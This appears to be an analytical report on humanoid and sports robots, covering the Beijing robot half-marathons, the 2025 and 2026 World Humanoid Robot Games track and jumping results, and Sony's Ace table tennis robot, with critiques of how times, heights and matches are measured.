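The human record of 57:20 corresponds to 6.13 m/s, which gives an elite runner with an assumed leg length of 0.90 metres a Froude number of about 4.3. At that speed, the runner would need legs only 0.74 metres long to match the robot's Froude number, so longer legs alone do not explain the robot's faster time. The robot was 14 percent faster than the human record, or about 11 percent faster after adjusting for the assumed difference in leg length.

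The cost of transport measures efficiency:

CoT = P / (mgv)

Cost of transport is power divided by weight and speed. Dividing power by speed gives the energy used per metre, and dividing by weight makes large and small bodies comparable. According to the American Physical Society (2021), human walking uses about 2.5 joules per kilogram per metre, roughly 30 percent less than running. Dividing by gravitational acceleration gives a cost of transport of about 0.25 for walking and 0.36 for running. In De's model, the Honor robot uses about 400 watts at 7 m/s. Assuming the robot weighs 50 kilograms, its cost of transport is about 0.12, a third of a human runner's.

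That comparison favors the robot. The human figure counts energy from food, much of which the muscles lose as heat, while the robot's figure counts electricity and comes from a model rather than a measurement. A low cost of transport also doesn't guarantee a long run. Ségas and colleagues point out that an efficient gait can still put too much load on one joint and overheat its motor, and the robot shuts down as soon as any motor gets too hot.

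### Falls, pushes and rough ground

Falls per kilometre would be a useful measure of reliability, but most tests are too short to estimate it. Cassie fell twice in 5 kilometres. If falls happen at random at a constant rate, that result is compatible with anything from one fall every 700 metres to one every 20 kilometres.

Researchers can collect more data by pushing simulated robots. *AnSER* (2026), which tests a method for keeping humanoids balanced, uses 2,000 random disturbances and counts a recovery when the robot's speed returns to within 0.05 m/s of its target. It also records how long the recovery takes and how far the robot strays. *Push the Limit* used shoves that changed the robot's speed by 1 m/s, with 50 trials in each condition. The robot recovered every time at 5.5 m/s, but at 6.5 m/s it recovered from 72 percent of sideways shoves and 56 percent of backward ones. A robot near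 its top speed has little torque left to catch itself, so a fast time on an empty track may be a poor guide to how well it would recover from being jostled.

Tests on rough ground usually report the share of robots that reach a target. In *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), 1,000 simulated humanoids face stairs with 20-centimetre steps, ramps, gaps and other obstacles, and each has 15 seconds to get within 25 centimetres of its goal. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) tests 100 four-legged robots over 10 metres of terrain, but calculates cost of transport only for those that finish. A policy that fails on the hardest ground can therefore look more efficient than one that uses a lot of energy to cross it.

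### Locomotion benchmarks

Running has no benchmark that most laboratories share. The *Hiking in the Wild* team found no reusable code or common test, so it had to rebuild a rival method. *AGILE* (2026) lists HumanoidBench, a set of simulated movement and handling tasks, and notes that an IEEE study group is working on standard measures of stability and safety. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) proposes a standard for the body alone, which would compare each joint with its human counterpart using bench tests and a few task trials. The closest thing to a running benchmark is a fixed series of commands that a team gives to several policies.

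Wei and colleagues tested four training methods in simulation at commanded speeds from 0 to 6 m/s, in steps of 0.1 m/s. The speed error is the average gap between commanded and actual speed.

| Training method | Top average speed | Speed error |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-Gym | 3.90 m/s | 0.039 m/s |
| AMP | 4.75 m/s | 0.106 m/s |
| AI-CPG | 4.82 m/s | 0.080 m/s |
| SPRINT | 5.96 m/s | 0.066 m/s |

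SPRINT, the team's own method, was clearly the fastest. The paper also reports that SPRINT had the lowest speed error, but its own figures show a lower error for Humanoid-Gym. This is probably because Humanoid-Gym never reached the speeds at which errors are largest, so the average error is not very informative without the top speed. The team also trained the competing methods itself, and their developers might have achieved better results with them.

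*Push the Limit* includes a turning test, in which a simulated robot has to run at 6.5 m/s while turning at 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees) per second. A robot that did this perfectly would run in a circle with a radius of 18.6 metres. The team's policy ran in a circle with a radius of 24.2 metres. Of three versions with other designs for the policy's short-term memory, two ran in circles about twice as wide and one fell. All four had held 6.5 m/s in a straight line, so a sprint would not have revealed these differences. The result is relevant to racing because the bends on the track at the 2026 Games had a radius of about 26.5 metres in the GMO robot's lane.

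### What a race time leaves out

A finishing time doesn't show how close the robot came to failing. The GMO robot finished the 1,500 metres one degree below the temperature at which its software would have slowed it down, and only seven of the 35 entrants finished. A time also doesn't separate good running from good navigation. The GMO team trained a lane detector on 3,000 images that a person had filmed while running in 30 stadiums, and corrected the robot's camera image for the rocking of its head. In the 400-metre semifinal, the robot drifted diagonally across its lane and fell after about five seconds, even though it was using the same running policy that had got it through the first round.

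Races also don't test many things a working robot has to do. Zhenyu Gan, who studies legged movement at Syracuse University, says in Munoz (2026), *A Robot Broke the Half-Marathon World Record. What Comes Next?*, that uneven terrain, obstacles and safety will require significant advances in perception and adaptability. The *Push the Limit* policy has no camera input and was trained only on mild slopes and bumps, so it would need added sensors to handle stairs.

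Some design choices that improve a robot's race time make it worse at other work. De estimates that a robot with gears for running wastes power when it walks, and that its larger motors add weight and bump into things in homes and factories. A warehouse operator who chose a robot by its half-marathon time might therefore get a worse machine for the job.

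## The Beijing robot half-marathons of 2025 and 2026

Most laboratory tests of running robots last seconds or minutes, so they are weak evidence of whether a humanoid can keep going for an hour. Two half-marathons in Beijing E-Town, a technology district in the south of the city, give better evidence. Teams raced humanoids there over 21.0975 kilometres of road and parkland on 19 April 2025 and again on 19 April 2026. The winner's average speed more than tripled between the two races, from 2.19 to 6.97 metres per second (m/s).

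| Runner | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra, 2025 winner | 2:40:42 | 2.19 m/s |
| Fastest man in Beijing, 2025 | 1:02:36 | 5.62 m/s |
| Fastest man in Beijing, 2026 | 1:07:47 | 5.19 m/s |
| Jacob Kiplimo, human world record | 57:20 | 6.13 m/s |
| Honor's Lightning, autonomous, 2026 winner | 50:26 | 6.97 m/s |
| Honor's Lightning, remote-controlled, 2026 | 48:19 | 7.28 m/s |

### The 2025 race

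The first race was due on 13 April, but bad weather delayed it by almost a week. The course led from Nanhaizi Park to a business park beside Tongming Lake. Robots and people followed the same route on tracks separated by barriers or green belts, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon to Be Held in Beijing E-Town* (2025). The robots started a minute apart, Global Times reported. Minibuses carrying engineers and substitute robots drove behind them, and aid stations stocked batteries and tools.

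The organisers counted 20 teams, six of which finished. Bloomberg's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) reports 21 robots, with only four finishing within four hours, so the other two finishers probably came in later. According to iRunFar (2025), only Tiangong Ultra beat the limit of 3 hours and 10 minutes for human runners.

One robot fell at the starting line, another's head fell off, and a third collapsed and broke into pieces. A large robot with fans around its arms went out of control and hit the barricade. Vice reported that nearly every robot fell at some point, and handlers sprayed overheating machines with coolant.

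Not all of this is evidence of the technology's limits. Students built the smallest entrant, the 75-centimetre Little Giant, and did not intend it to go beyond the first three miles. The robot that fell at the start was a G1 made by Unitree, one of China's largest humanoid manufacturers. Unitree said that it had not entered the race and that a third-party team had mishandled the robot, according to TechNode (2025). It also told Bloomberg that its customer had not used Unitree's algorithms. If so, the fall reflects that team's software or handling more than the G1's hardware.

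Tiangong Ultra, a robot from the government-backed institute X-Humanoid, followed a man who ran ahead of it with a signalling device on his lower back. Bloomberg writes that the robot was mimicking his moves, but a device in that position more plausibly gave the robot his location than the motion of his legs. The robot's policy would then have handled balance and footsteps while the man chose the path and pace. The rules permitted this, but Tiangong Ultra was not an independent robot, because a person navigated for it.

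Most of its rivals had a joystick operator running alongside, and a few were on leashes. Alan Fern of Oregon State University told Vice that people should think of the 2025 robots as something like remote-control cars without wheels.

Tiangong Ultra fell once. Bloomberg says it used three batteries, which implies two changes, while TechNode reports three changes. Either way, the stops cannot have taken much time, because its team said it ran at 7 to 8 kilometres per hour and it averaged 7.9 over the whole race, stops included. Even at its top speed of 12 kilometres per hour, it would have needed an hour and three-quarters to finish.

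A robot from the startup Noetix crossed the line third but dropped to fourth after a penalty of more than an hour for using three substitutes. Its team complained that the organisers had changed the rule. The rules published in March had set the penalty at ten minutes per substitute, which would have come to half an hour.

### The 2026 race

The second race went roughly the other way, from a street beside Tongming Lake to Nanhaizi Park. 孙 describes a mix of main roads, a stretch used for international car racing, and parkland. Yang and Li (2026) report in *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon* that the organisers also added curves and slopes. Times from the two years are therefore not strictly comparable, but the new course should have made the 2026 times slower.

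Over 100 teams had entered more than 300 robots from 26 brands by the close of registration, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026). That is about three robots per team. No organisation could enter more than three teams with the same model.

The 38 percent figure for autonomous teams comes from the same announcement, so it describes what teams had signed up to do in March. Yang and Li put the share at more than 40 percent in their report on the race. The organising committee later counted 47 finishers from 102 teams. Eighteen finishers navigated autonomously and 29 were remotely controlled.

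If 38 percent of the 102 teams started as autonomous, these counts imply that about 46 percent of both the autonomous teams (about 39) and the remote-controlled teams (about 63) finished. If the autonomous share was 42 percent, the rates were about 42 percent for autonomous teams and 49 percent for remote-controlled ones. Having a human operator apparently did little to improve a team's chance of finishing, which suggests that most robots dropped out because of falls, heat or broken parts rather than because they got lost. However, stronger teams may have been more likely to choose autonomy, which would hide some of the advantage of having an operator.

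The overall finishing rate rose from 30 percent to 46 percent, although the organisers had shortened the time limit. Falls are harder to compare because AP's report, which PBS carried, describes two incidents but gives no total. One robot fell flat at the start and another hit a barrier.

Honor, a phone maker new to robotics, took all three podium places with autonomous robots. The second and third finished in about 51 and 53 minutes.

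Each team could still have up to three support staff, according to razomua.media's *Robot Ran Faster Than a Human*. With a judge's agreement, they could change a battery, bring in a backup robot or deal with a fall. razomua.media is a small outlet, but its account is consistent with the rule that people could intervene for autonomous teams in only four situations.

It is unclear whether the winner, Lightning, changed its batteries. According to Caixin Global (2026), it has two hot-swappable batteries, so a handler can replace one while the other powers the robot. Lightning may not have needed a change. De's model gives a power of 400 watts for running at 7 m/s, so a 50-minute run would take about 340 watt-hours. A lithium-ion pack of that size weighs two or three kilograms, which a robot as tall as an adult can easily carry.

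### The crash near the finish

Gizmodo's *This Goofy Humanoid Robot Can Run a Half Marathon Faster Than You* describes a video of one of Honor's robots crashing on the final straight, within sight of the finish line. The robot veered to the side of the road, hit the advertising boards, spun all the way round in the air and fell. It did not get up on its own. Several men in vests, one carrying a stretcher, ran out and lifted it to its feet. It then ran on the spot for a while.

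The press disagreed over whether the robot that crashed was the winner or the remote-controlled one. Smithsonian magazine, relying on the *New York Times*, said it was the winner. Gizmodo said it was the remote-controlled robot and corrected the caption on the video, and BroBible (2026) agreed with Gizmodo. Scientific American wrote only that "the Lightning robot" crashed, but both robots were called Lightning.

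The accounts share so many details that they probably describe a single crash. Gizmodo's is the most likely to be right because it addressed the mix-up, while a reporter who knew only that "Lightning" had fallen could easily have assumed it was the champion. The widespread story that the winner had to be helped up is therefore probably wrong. If so, the best argument against calling the winner independent is that it ran a mapped and rehearsed course.

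The crash would not necessarily have disqualified a human runner, because falling is not against the rules. SPIKES's *Fall On Floor* (2016) recounts how Jemima Sumgong fell and hit her head 21 miles into the 2016 London Marathon, then got up and won. World Athletics, the sport's governing body, lets officials and people designated by the organisers help a fallen athlete to stand, but does not let them help the athlete along the course. The lift would probably have been legal if the men in vests were race staff, but it would not have been if they were Honor's own crew, as Scientific American's word "handlers" implies.

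Other parts of the Beijing rules differ much more from those of human racing. A battery change resembles a drink at an aid station, but it restores a robot to full power in seconds, which no drink can do for a runner. Switching to a backup robot has no legitimate human equivalent, because replacing a runner partway through the race would be cheating.

### Where the one-year gain came from

Part of the gain came from a change in who raced. Bloomberg noted that several of China's most promising robotics companies stayed away in 2025, and Unitree was busy preparing for a robot fighting event. In 2026 the field included nearly all the major Chinese manufacturers. The 2025 winner may therefore not have been the fastest humanoid that could have entered that year.

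Comparing the same model across both years gives a better measure of progress. Tiangong Ultra (spelled Tien Kung Ultra by some outlets) raced again in 2026, and Zhou reported that one finished in about an hour and a quarter. Its average speed of 4.7 m/s was a little over twice that of 2025. Honor's robot, a newcomer with a body built for racing, was about 50 percent faster than that, which accounts for the rest of the threefold gain. Doubling a robot's speed in one year is still remarkable, and Tiangong Ultra did so without a man running in front of it, as it had in 2025.

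Fern attributes the improvement to companies putting more engineering and money into a problem whose science was already known. In 2025 he called the first race "more of a hardware endurance demonstration" than one of artificial intelligence, according to Smithsonian magazine. After the second race, he noted that the previous year's robots had been slow and many had broken, while the new ones held together.

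The speed at which newcomers caught up supports his view. Du Xiaodi, an Honor engineer who coached the winning robot, told Yang and Li that the company had moved from phones to robots "in just one year". 李 describes another entrant, 智身科技 (Zhishen Technology), which built a racing humanoid in a little over two months by reusing the motors of its four-legged robots. Companies can only move that fast when the basic methods are widely available. The rewards also grew, from a first prize of 5,000 yuan (roughly 700 dollars) in 2025 to the industrial orders worth over a million yuan that the 2026 winner was to receive.

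Zhenyu Gan of Syracuse University gives slightly different causes in Munoz: energy efficiency, control and body design, "especially with a known benchmark". The effect of a known benchmark deserves more attention than it has had. In 2025, teams were finding out what a robot half-marathon demanded. By 2026 they knew the distance, the kind of road and how robots had failed, and they could design for those conditions.

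Fern's phrase about hardware fits the first race better than the second. In 2026, eighteen teams finished with robots that steered using their own sensors, which better motors alone can't explain. That result doesn't refute his larger claim, because driverless cars have long located themselves on prepared maps. Adapting the technique to a body that bounces with every stride is a difficult engineering problem, but it doesn't obviously require new science.

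Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics sees the race as a sign that the field is now large enough for the hard work to begin in earnest. The figures support his point about scale. The number of teams grew fivefold and the number of universities tenfold, with entrants from Germany, France, Portugal and Brazil. Yang and Li put worldwide humanoid shipments in 2025 at about 17,000, of which Chinese companies supplied 14,000.

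Shipments do not show that the robots do useful work. Fern told the *New York Times* that the harder question is how a half-marathon win translates into productivity and profit. Honor's Du suggested only that the liquid cooling and structural reliability could be applied in industry, and did not mention the running itself. Fern is explaining why the robots got faster, and Hurst is describing how many people now have the means to work on what comes next, so their views do not really conflict.

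### What a closed, rehearsed course can test

A rehearsed course is a good test of endurance, because knowing the route doesn't keep knee motors from heating up or bolts from working loose. A robot that covers 21 kilometres at racing speed has shown that its body can withstand the load. A sprint can't show this because it ends before the motors heat up much, and most laboratory demonstrations can't show it either.

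The same course is a poor test of judgment. Yang and Li write that the autonomous robots had to locate themselves, plan a path and avoid moving obstacles in real time. But barriers kept people out, so the moving obstacles were mostly other robots, which officials released 30 seconds apart. If all 102 teams started, the last robot set off about 50 minutes after the first, when a robot as fast as the winner could already have finished. Faster robots still had to overtake slower ones, but the course was never as crowded as the first kilometre of a city marathon.

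Rodney Brooks's criticism of support crews applies more strongly to the 2025 race, when engineers ran behind the robots with their computers, than to the 2026 race, when the organisers banned followers on foot. He is still right that the crews matter, because finishing with a crew nearby does not show that a robot could have finished alone. Elite human runners also get help, such as pacemakers and drinks tables, but no one follows them with a replacement runner. Crews also let teams run their robots close to their limits, since someone could collect a robot if it fell. A delivery company could not operate that way.

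Brooks also compares the event to the old races between horses and cars, and says that it doesn't matter. He is right that beating a human proves little about usefulness, but he is too dismissive, because the finishing rate is informative whether or not people also race. More than half of the teams failed to finish a course that the organisers had offered to map for them. That failure rate is more relevant than the time of 50:26 to anyone deciding how far to trust a humanoid over several hours of work. A breakdown of causes would make it more useful, since a dead battery, a broken ankle and a missed time limit need different fixes. Some of the data should exist in the judges' logs.

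The organisers seem to have recognised that a road race leaves much untested. They scheduled a rescue challenge with a simulated disaster area and 17 obstacles for the day before the 2026 half-marathon. The next half-marathon, in April 2027, could be more informative than the first two if the route and rules stay the same as in 2026. Any change in the finishing rate would then be much easier to interpret than the rise from 30 to 46 percent, which came with a new course, a shorter time limit and a different set of companies.

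## Track and field at the World Humanoid Robot Games

The World Humanoid Robot Games are closer to a repeated test than the half-marathons are. In August 2025 and again in August 2026, robots raced over the same distances in the same indoor hall, Beijing's National Speed Skating Oval, so differences in route or weather did not affect the results. The organisers did change some of the rules. The winning results below come from Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026), and *Autonomous athletes* (相, 2026) compares them with the human records given here.

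| Event | 2025 winner | 2026 winner | Human record quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26 |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m | 2.45 m |

Two of these figures are misleading: the 21.50 seconds and the 2.45 metres.

### What the clock measured

Tiangong Ultra's official time of 21.50 seconds in the 2025 final includes the 0.8 multiplier for robots running without remote control, so its actual time was about 26.9 seconds. A Unitree H1 crossed the line first, according to 环球网, and *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing* (Yu, 2025) lists times of 22.08 and 24.53 seconds for the two remote-controlled H1s. Tiangong Ultra therefore improved from about 26.9 seconds to 8.64, more than the headlines suggested. The 2025 times for 400 and 1,500 metres probably need no correction, because H1s won both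 races and remote-controlled robots got no multiplier.

Few robots competed autonomously in 2025. *Guangdong humanoid robots sprint to victory at Beijing world games* (Wang, 2025) describes Tiangong as the only fully autonomous competitor in the 100 metres. *Androids Shatter Human Records at Second Humanoid Robots Olympics in Beijing* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that many operators ran beside their robots in 2025 and that some robots knocked them over. In 2026 the organisers required full autonomy in every track event except the 100- and 400-metre obstacle races, and operators gave only the start command.

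They also cut the time limit for the 100 metres from three minutes to one, according to the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). A robot that walked the distance at 1.4 metres per second (m/s) would have met the old limit but not the new one.

Timing is similar to that in human athletics. Under the organizing committee's 2025 rule book, the clock runs from the gun until the robot's torso, not its head, arms or legs, reaches the finish line. Robots start standing up, without blocks. An operator has to send the start command after the gun, so the robot's time includes a person's reaction time, probably about two-tenths of a second. Both differences put the robots at a slight disadvantage. The lane rules are more lenient than in human races. A robot that cut inside its lane on a bend got a three-second penalty, whereas officials would normally disqualify a human runner.

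In 2026 the robots raced in two size groups, large and small, and only the large group beat the human records. The small-group winners took 11.98 seconds for 100 metres and 45.66 seconds for 400 metres, according to the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026). Almost any adult would be slower over both distances.

In the large group, all five finalists in the 100 metres beat Bolt's time, 相 reports. The four robots in the 400-metre final finished in 38.15, 39.45, 39.66 and 40.08 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026), so even the slowest beat the human record by almost three seconds. This depth is less impressive because several teams ran the same machine. The 400-metre winner was a Tiangong Ultra, and the other three finalists were all Honor Lightnings, the model that won the half-marathon.

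The 100-metre record also fell quickly during the week. A Tiangong Ultra ran 9.39 seconds on the opening day, another ran 8.86 in the semifinal, and the winner ran 8.64 in the final, an 8 percent improvement in four days. Human sprinters took from 1968 to 2009 to lower their record by less than 4 percent, from 9.95 to 9.58. The robot teams either held back in the early rounds or were still making their robots faster by adjusting software between races. In both cases, 8.64 seconds is unlikely to be near the hardware's limit.

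### Speed by distance

The table converts the times to average speeds to make the races easier to compare. For the 2025 sprint, it uses the H1's 22.08 seconds. The half-marathon figures are from April of each year.

| Distance | Robots, 2025 | Robots, 2026 | Human record | Robots' lead, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 4.5 m/s | 11.6 m/s | 10.4 m/s | 11% |
| 400 m | 4.5 m/s | 10.5 m/s | 9.3 m/s | 13% |
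| 1,500 m | 3.8 m/s | 10.6 m/s | 7.3 m/s | 45% |
| Half-marathon | 2.2 m/s | 7.0 m/s | 6.1 m/s | 14% |

Humans run 30 percent slower over 1,500 metres than over 100 metres. A sprinter can draw on energy already stored in the muscles, but that runs out quickly, so a 1,500-metre runner depends mostly on how fast the body can take in and use oxygen. The two events test different abilities, and no athlete holds both records.

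The 2026 robots slowed by less than 9 percent over the same range, and the 1,500-metre winner was slightly faster than the 400-metre winner. Even this small drop may be due to the schedule. The 400- and 1,500-metre finals took place on the second day, and the 9.39-second 100-metre heat the day before was run at 10.6 m/s, almost exactly the same speed. The 100-metre robots then had three more days to improve.

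The robot's speed is limited by how fast its joints can turn under load and how fast it can run without falling. These limits are much the same at all three distances, because a battery and motors do not tire in two and a half minutes as muscles do. The three races are therefore nearly one test of top speed, so the three broken records are closer to one achievement than to three.

The robots' lead grows from 11 percent in the sprint to 45 percent in the 1,500 metres because people slow down over the longer distance, so the 45 percent doesn't mean that robots are especially good at middle distances.

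Robots do slow down eventually, and less capable ones slow down sooner. The H1 lost about a sixth of its speed between 400 and 1,500 metres in 2025. The GMO team's Unitree G1, which nearly overheated, was about a fifth slower over 1,500 metres than over 100 in 2026. Honor's Lightning averaged 10.1 m/s in its best 400-metre final run, against 7.0 m/s in the half-marathon four months earlier. The flat curve therefore describes only the fastest 2026 robots, which either shed their heat for 142 seconds or had not yet built up enough to matter. A 10,000-metre race would test their endurance better than the 100, 400 and 1,500 metres combined.

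### How Tiangong Ultra changed

Tiangong Ultra kept its name between the two Games, but its performance limits changed considerably. Its lead developer, Guo Yijie, says in 新京报's *开赛两天连超人类纪录！解析天工Ultra如何竞速突围* (2026) that the joints gained a great deal of torque and speed, with more powerful motors and more reliable electronics. Yicai Global also reports better cooling and a lighter, more aerodynamic body. Honor rebuilt its robot too, lengthening the legs by 10 centimetres to 1.05 metres, according to Popa. At the same Froude number, the longer legs would raise speed by about 5 percent.

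Part of the year's gain therefore came from building robots specifically for sprinting. Euronews' *Robots sprint and play football at first world games in Beijing* (2025) reports that Unitree won four running events that year with a robot it sells for general use. In 2026, Unitree won no track medals. An investor at the Games told Yicai Global that robots built and heavily optimised for the competition tend to do better in it, and that the results do not represent robots' full real-world potential.

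Guo's team also tuned the control software separately for each kind of race, for acceleration in the 100 metres and for bends in the 400 and 1,500. The bends were hard, with a radius of about 26.5 metres, compared with at least 36 on a standard outdoor track. A robot that holds 10.5 m/s around such a bend needs a sideways acceleration of

v² / r = 10.5² / 26.5 ≈ 4.2 m/s²

or 0.42 times gravity, and has to lean inwards by about 23 degrees. The simulated robot in *Push the Limit* managed less than half that sideways acceleration in its turning test.

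The largest software change was in how the robot navigated. Yu writes that in 2025 Tiangong Ultra used lane-keeping methods from self-driving cars. A camera finds the white lines, software works out how far the robot is from the middle of the lane and which way it is pointing, and the robot steers to correct the difference. This gets harder with speed. At 11.6 m/s, a robot that starts in the middle of a 1.22-metre lane and points 3 degrees off course drifts sideways by 60 centimetres a second, so it reaches the line after about one second. The head also shakes with every stride, and the picture blurs.

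For 2026 the developers switched to map-based positioning, using simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). The robot estimates its position by matching what its sensors detect, such as the walls of the hall, against a stored map, so it can follow a planned path even when it can't see the lines. The engineers told Yicai Global that robots can now sprint within the course without continuously tracking the lines.

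The new method makes the robot faster but less independent in one respect. SLAM can build a map on the move, but a sprinter needs to know where its lane runs before the race starts, so the team almost certainly mapped the hall first. A robot that follows lane markings, such as the GMO team's, needs no map of the venue and could in principle run on a marked track it had never visited. If a prior map counts as help, the 2026 winner was three times as fast as the 2025 winner but did not meet a condition for independence that the 2025 winner met.

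### The wrong baseline for the high jump

Most reports compare the robot's 3.40-metre jump with Javier Sotomayor's 1993 world record of 2.45 metres, which he set with a run-up. The robots jumped from a standstill, off both feet, so the right comparison is the standing high jump. Athletes rarely contest that event now, though it was in the Olympics until 1912. The best mark is usually given as 1.90 metres, by the Swedish jumper Rune Almén in 1980. The robot's jump is 79 percent higher than Almén's mark, compared with 39 percent higher than Sotomayor's.

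The jumps are also measured differently. A human high jumper clears a bar one body part at a time. The robots had no bar, and the 2025 rules measured the height of the body's lowest point at the top of the jump. In 2026 officials scanned a chip or tag attached to the robot's lowest point, the referee Cui Jie explains in Global Times' *China's humanoid robots break records at WHRG* (2026). The nearest human equivalent is a standing jump on to a platform, where the feet have to get above the edge. The best of those are around 1.6 or 1.7 metres, half the height the robot jumped.

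A robot can also raise its feet by folding its legs, so a measurement at the feet can overstate how far its body rose. If the legs folded by half a metre, the body rose about 2.9 metres, which requires a take-off speed of √(2 × 9.81 × 2.9) ≈ 7.5 m/s, compared with 4.4 m/s for a person with an exceptional vertical leap of one metre. If the tag is on a foot, a knee could hang lower than the tag when the legs are folded far enough. These problems don't change the conclusion that the robot outjumped every human, but the second decimal place of the measured height means little.

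Springs would matter more, because they could store energy slowly and release it all at once. The government's summary of the 2026 changes does not mention lifting the 2025 ban on springs, but a forecast question about jumping should still state the ban.

The winning distance in the standing long jump rose from 1.25 metres in 2025 to 4.83 metres in 2026, well beyond the best human standing jump of about 3.73 metres. Hardly anyone reported a broken human record, presumably because the familiar baseline is the 8.95 metres that Mike Powell jumped with a run-up. The 2026 winning jump would not have been valid in 2025, when the landing area was only four metres long. The Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* (2026) mentions jumps of over seven metres. These may have broken the take-off rules, which the organisers had made more specific for 2026.

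### Robots that could not stop

The 100-metre robots had much more trouble stopping than running. The robot that ran the 9.39-second heat lost its balance afterwards and crashed. Most of that day's sprinters hit the padded wall and one caught fire, Randolph reports. After the final, staff sprayed robots with fire extinguishers and carried almost all of them away on stretchers, according to AP.

Hitting a padded wall does not by itself count against a robot, because human sprinters at indoor meetings also run into crash mats when the hall is short. The human sprinters, however, get up and walk away. This hall's straight is 110.43 metres long, according to the 2025 rules, which leaves about 10 metres between the finish and the bend. To stop in that distance from 11.6 m/s, a robot would have to lean back about 33 degrees and brake at 6.4 m/s², which is about two-thirds of gravity and faster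 than any human sprinter stops.

Poor perception is an unlikely cause, at least for Tiangong Ultra. A robot that can locate itself on a map of the hall can also locate the wall. Limited strength and training are more likely to make braking difficult. *Push the Limit* found in shove tests that a robot near its top speed has little torque to spare. Braking loads the legs in a similar way to a shove.

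Teams also had little reason to solve the problem. Time spent training a robot to brake, or weight added to make it sturdier, does not improve its race time and may add hundredths of a second. But under the same rule book, a high jump counts only if the robot lands steadily inside the marked area, so the jumping teams had to work on landing.

The organisers could fix this with a longer run-off and a rule that a time counts only if the robot is still standing ten seconds after the finish. The winning times would probably be slower, but they would be better evidence about robots that have to work near people. TechRadar's *Robots have smashed human world records for the 100m sprint* rightly calls stopping safely the biggest hurdle for such robots. Guo told 新京报 that turning high performance into high stability and reliability needs further development.

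Robots are still far slower than humans in the 4 × 100-metre relay. Team Tiangong won in 4 minutes 11.44 seconds, and no other team finished. The human record is 36.84 seconds, and four separate 100-metre runs at 8.64 seconds each would take under 35. The official time may include penalties, which under the 2025 rules could reach 60 seconds for each missed handover. Even with the maximum penalty for all three handovers, the robots would have spent over 71 seconds on the track, about twice as long as four separate sprints. A team member told Global Times that the handover was among the biggest difficulties, because large robots following preset paths on a track 2.1 metres wide easily collide.

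*视频|百米新纪录8.64秒！中国人形机器人再创新纪录* (张, 2026), however, reports that a Tiangong Ultra won a new five-part event in 7 minutes 38 seconds. It ran, carried a heavy load, passed an object, grasped a target and got around obstacles without human control. This would be good evidence that the sprinters can do more than sprint, but the pictures and video came from UBTech, the developer's largest shareholder. Two days before the Games ended, 新京报 had also reported that a different model, Tiangong 3.0, would enter the event. If Tiangong 3.0 competed instead, the result shows only that the developer can build a versatile robot and a fast one, not that it has built one robot that is both.

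## Matches against human players in table tennis, drone racing and soccer

A robot sprinter can follow a path its engineers planned before the race, but a plan like that soon fails against an opponent. A table tennis robot has to see the ball, predict its flight and bring the racket to the right place at the right angle, while its opponent chooses shots to make that difficult. People also learn as they play. If a robot returns short serves badly, a good opponent will notice within a few points and keep serving short.

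Match results are harder to interpret than times because they depend on the opponent. The robot that ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds would have run about the same time against any rivals, but an 11–4 win means little without knowing how good the opponent was. Guilherme Maeda, who leads performance evaluation for Sony's table tennis robot, says in Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) that warm-up, fatigue and confidence also affect how well the same person plays on a given day. A match against a human is a demanding test, but this variation means researchers cannot repeat it exactly.

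### Sony's Ace and its cameras

Engineers have built table tennis robots since 1983, but for decades the robots could at best compete with amateurs. In 2024 Google DeepMind's robot, an industrial arm on rails, won 13 of 29 matches against people it had not played before. It beat every beginner and about half of the intermediate players, but lost to every advanced player. It couldn't serve, so its opponents served every point. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) notes that researchers often tested earlier robots with modified equipment, usually to limit the ball's speed and spin.

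Peter Dürr and colleagues at Sony AI presented Ace in *Nature* in April 2026. It is also an arm on rails, but Sony designed it only for table tennis. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ace has eight joints, covers an area 3.6 metres square and swings its racket at up to 22 m/s. An elite player's racket reaches about 20 m/s in a smash.

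The robot's sensors and computers are separate from its arm. Nine ordinary cameras locate the ball in three dimensions 200 times a second. Three other units measure the ball's spin with event-based sensors, which register only changes in the image and so can follow very fast motion. In each unit, moving mirrors keep the ball in view of a telephoto lens. One computer calculates the ball's position, another calculates its spin, and a third controls the arm.

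This equipment gives Ace a large advantage in reaction time. Sony AI puts Ace's total delay at 20.2 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 for elite players. A ball at 20 m/s travels about 40 centimetres before Ace reacts and 4.6 metres before an elite player does. The table is 2.74 metres long, so a person who waited to see a smash leave the racket would react too late. Good players therefore read the opponent's body and racket before contact, whereas Ace can rely on measurements of the ball.

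Accuracy is at least as hard to achieve as speed. Mukai and colleagues calculate that, for a shot from two metres behind the net, tilting the racket by an extra sixth of a degree moves the landing point by 10 centimetres. At full speed the racket also trails its commanded position by up to 12.8 centimetres, which is enough to miss the ball. The team measured this lag for each joint and built it into the simulator used to train the policy, so the policy learned to compensate. The resulting model predicted the racket's position to within about half a millimetre on average.

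Ace can also handle balls that its designers could not easily simulate. AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) reports that Ace changed its stroke when a ball clipped the net, and that it returned more than 75 percent of balls with spins of up to 450 radians per second (about 72 turns per second), roughly half the heaviest spin in the sport.

### Ace's record against elite and professional players

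The results in the *Nature* paper come from matches in April 2025. Ace played two professionals from the Japanese league and five elite players, who had each played for more than ten years and trained for an average of 20 hours a week. It won three of the five matches against the elite players. It lost both against the professionals but won one game against one of them.

Sony then improved the robot by making parts of the base lighter, fitting stronger motors to two joints, enlarging the policy's neural network and rewarding the policy for moving into position early. In a simulation of real match movements, the old motor at the second joint came within 6 percent of its torque limit, while the new one stayed below half of its limit.

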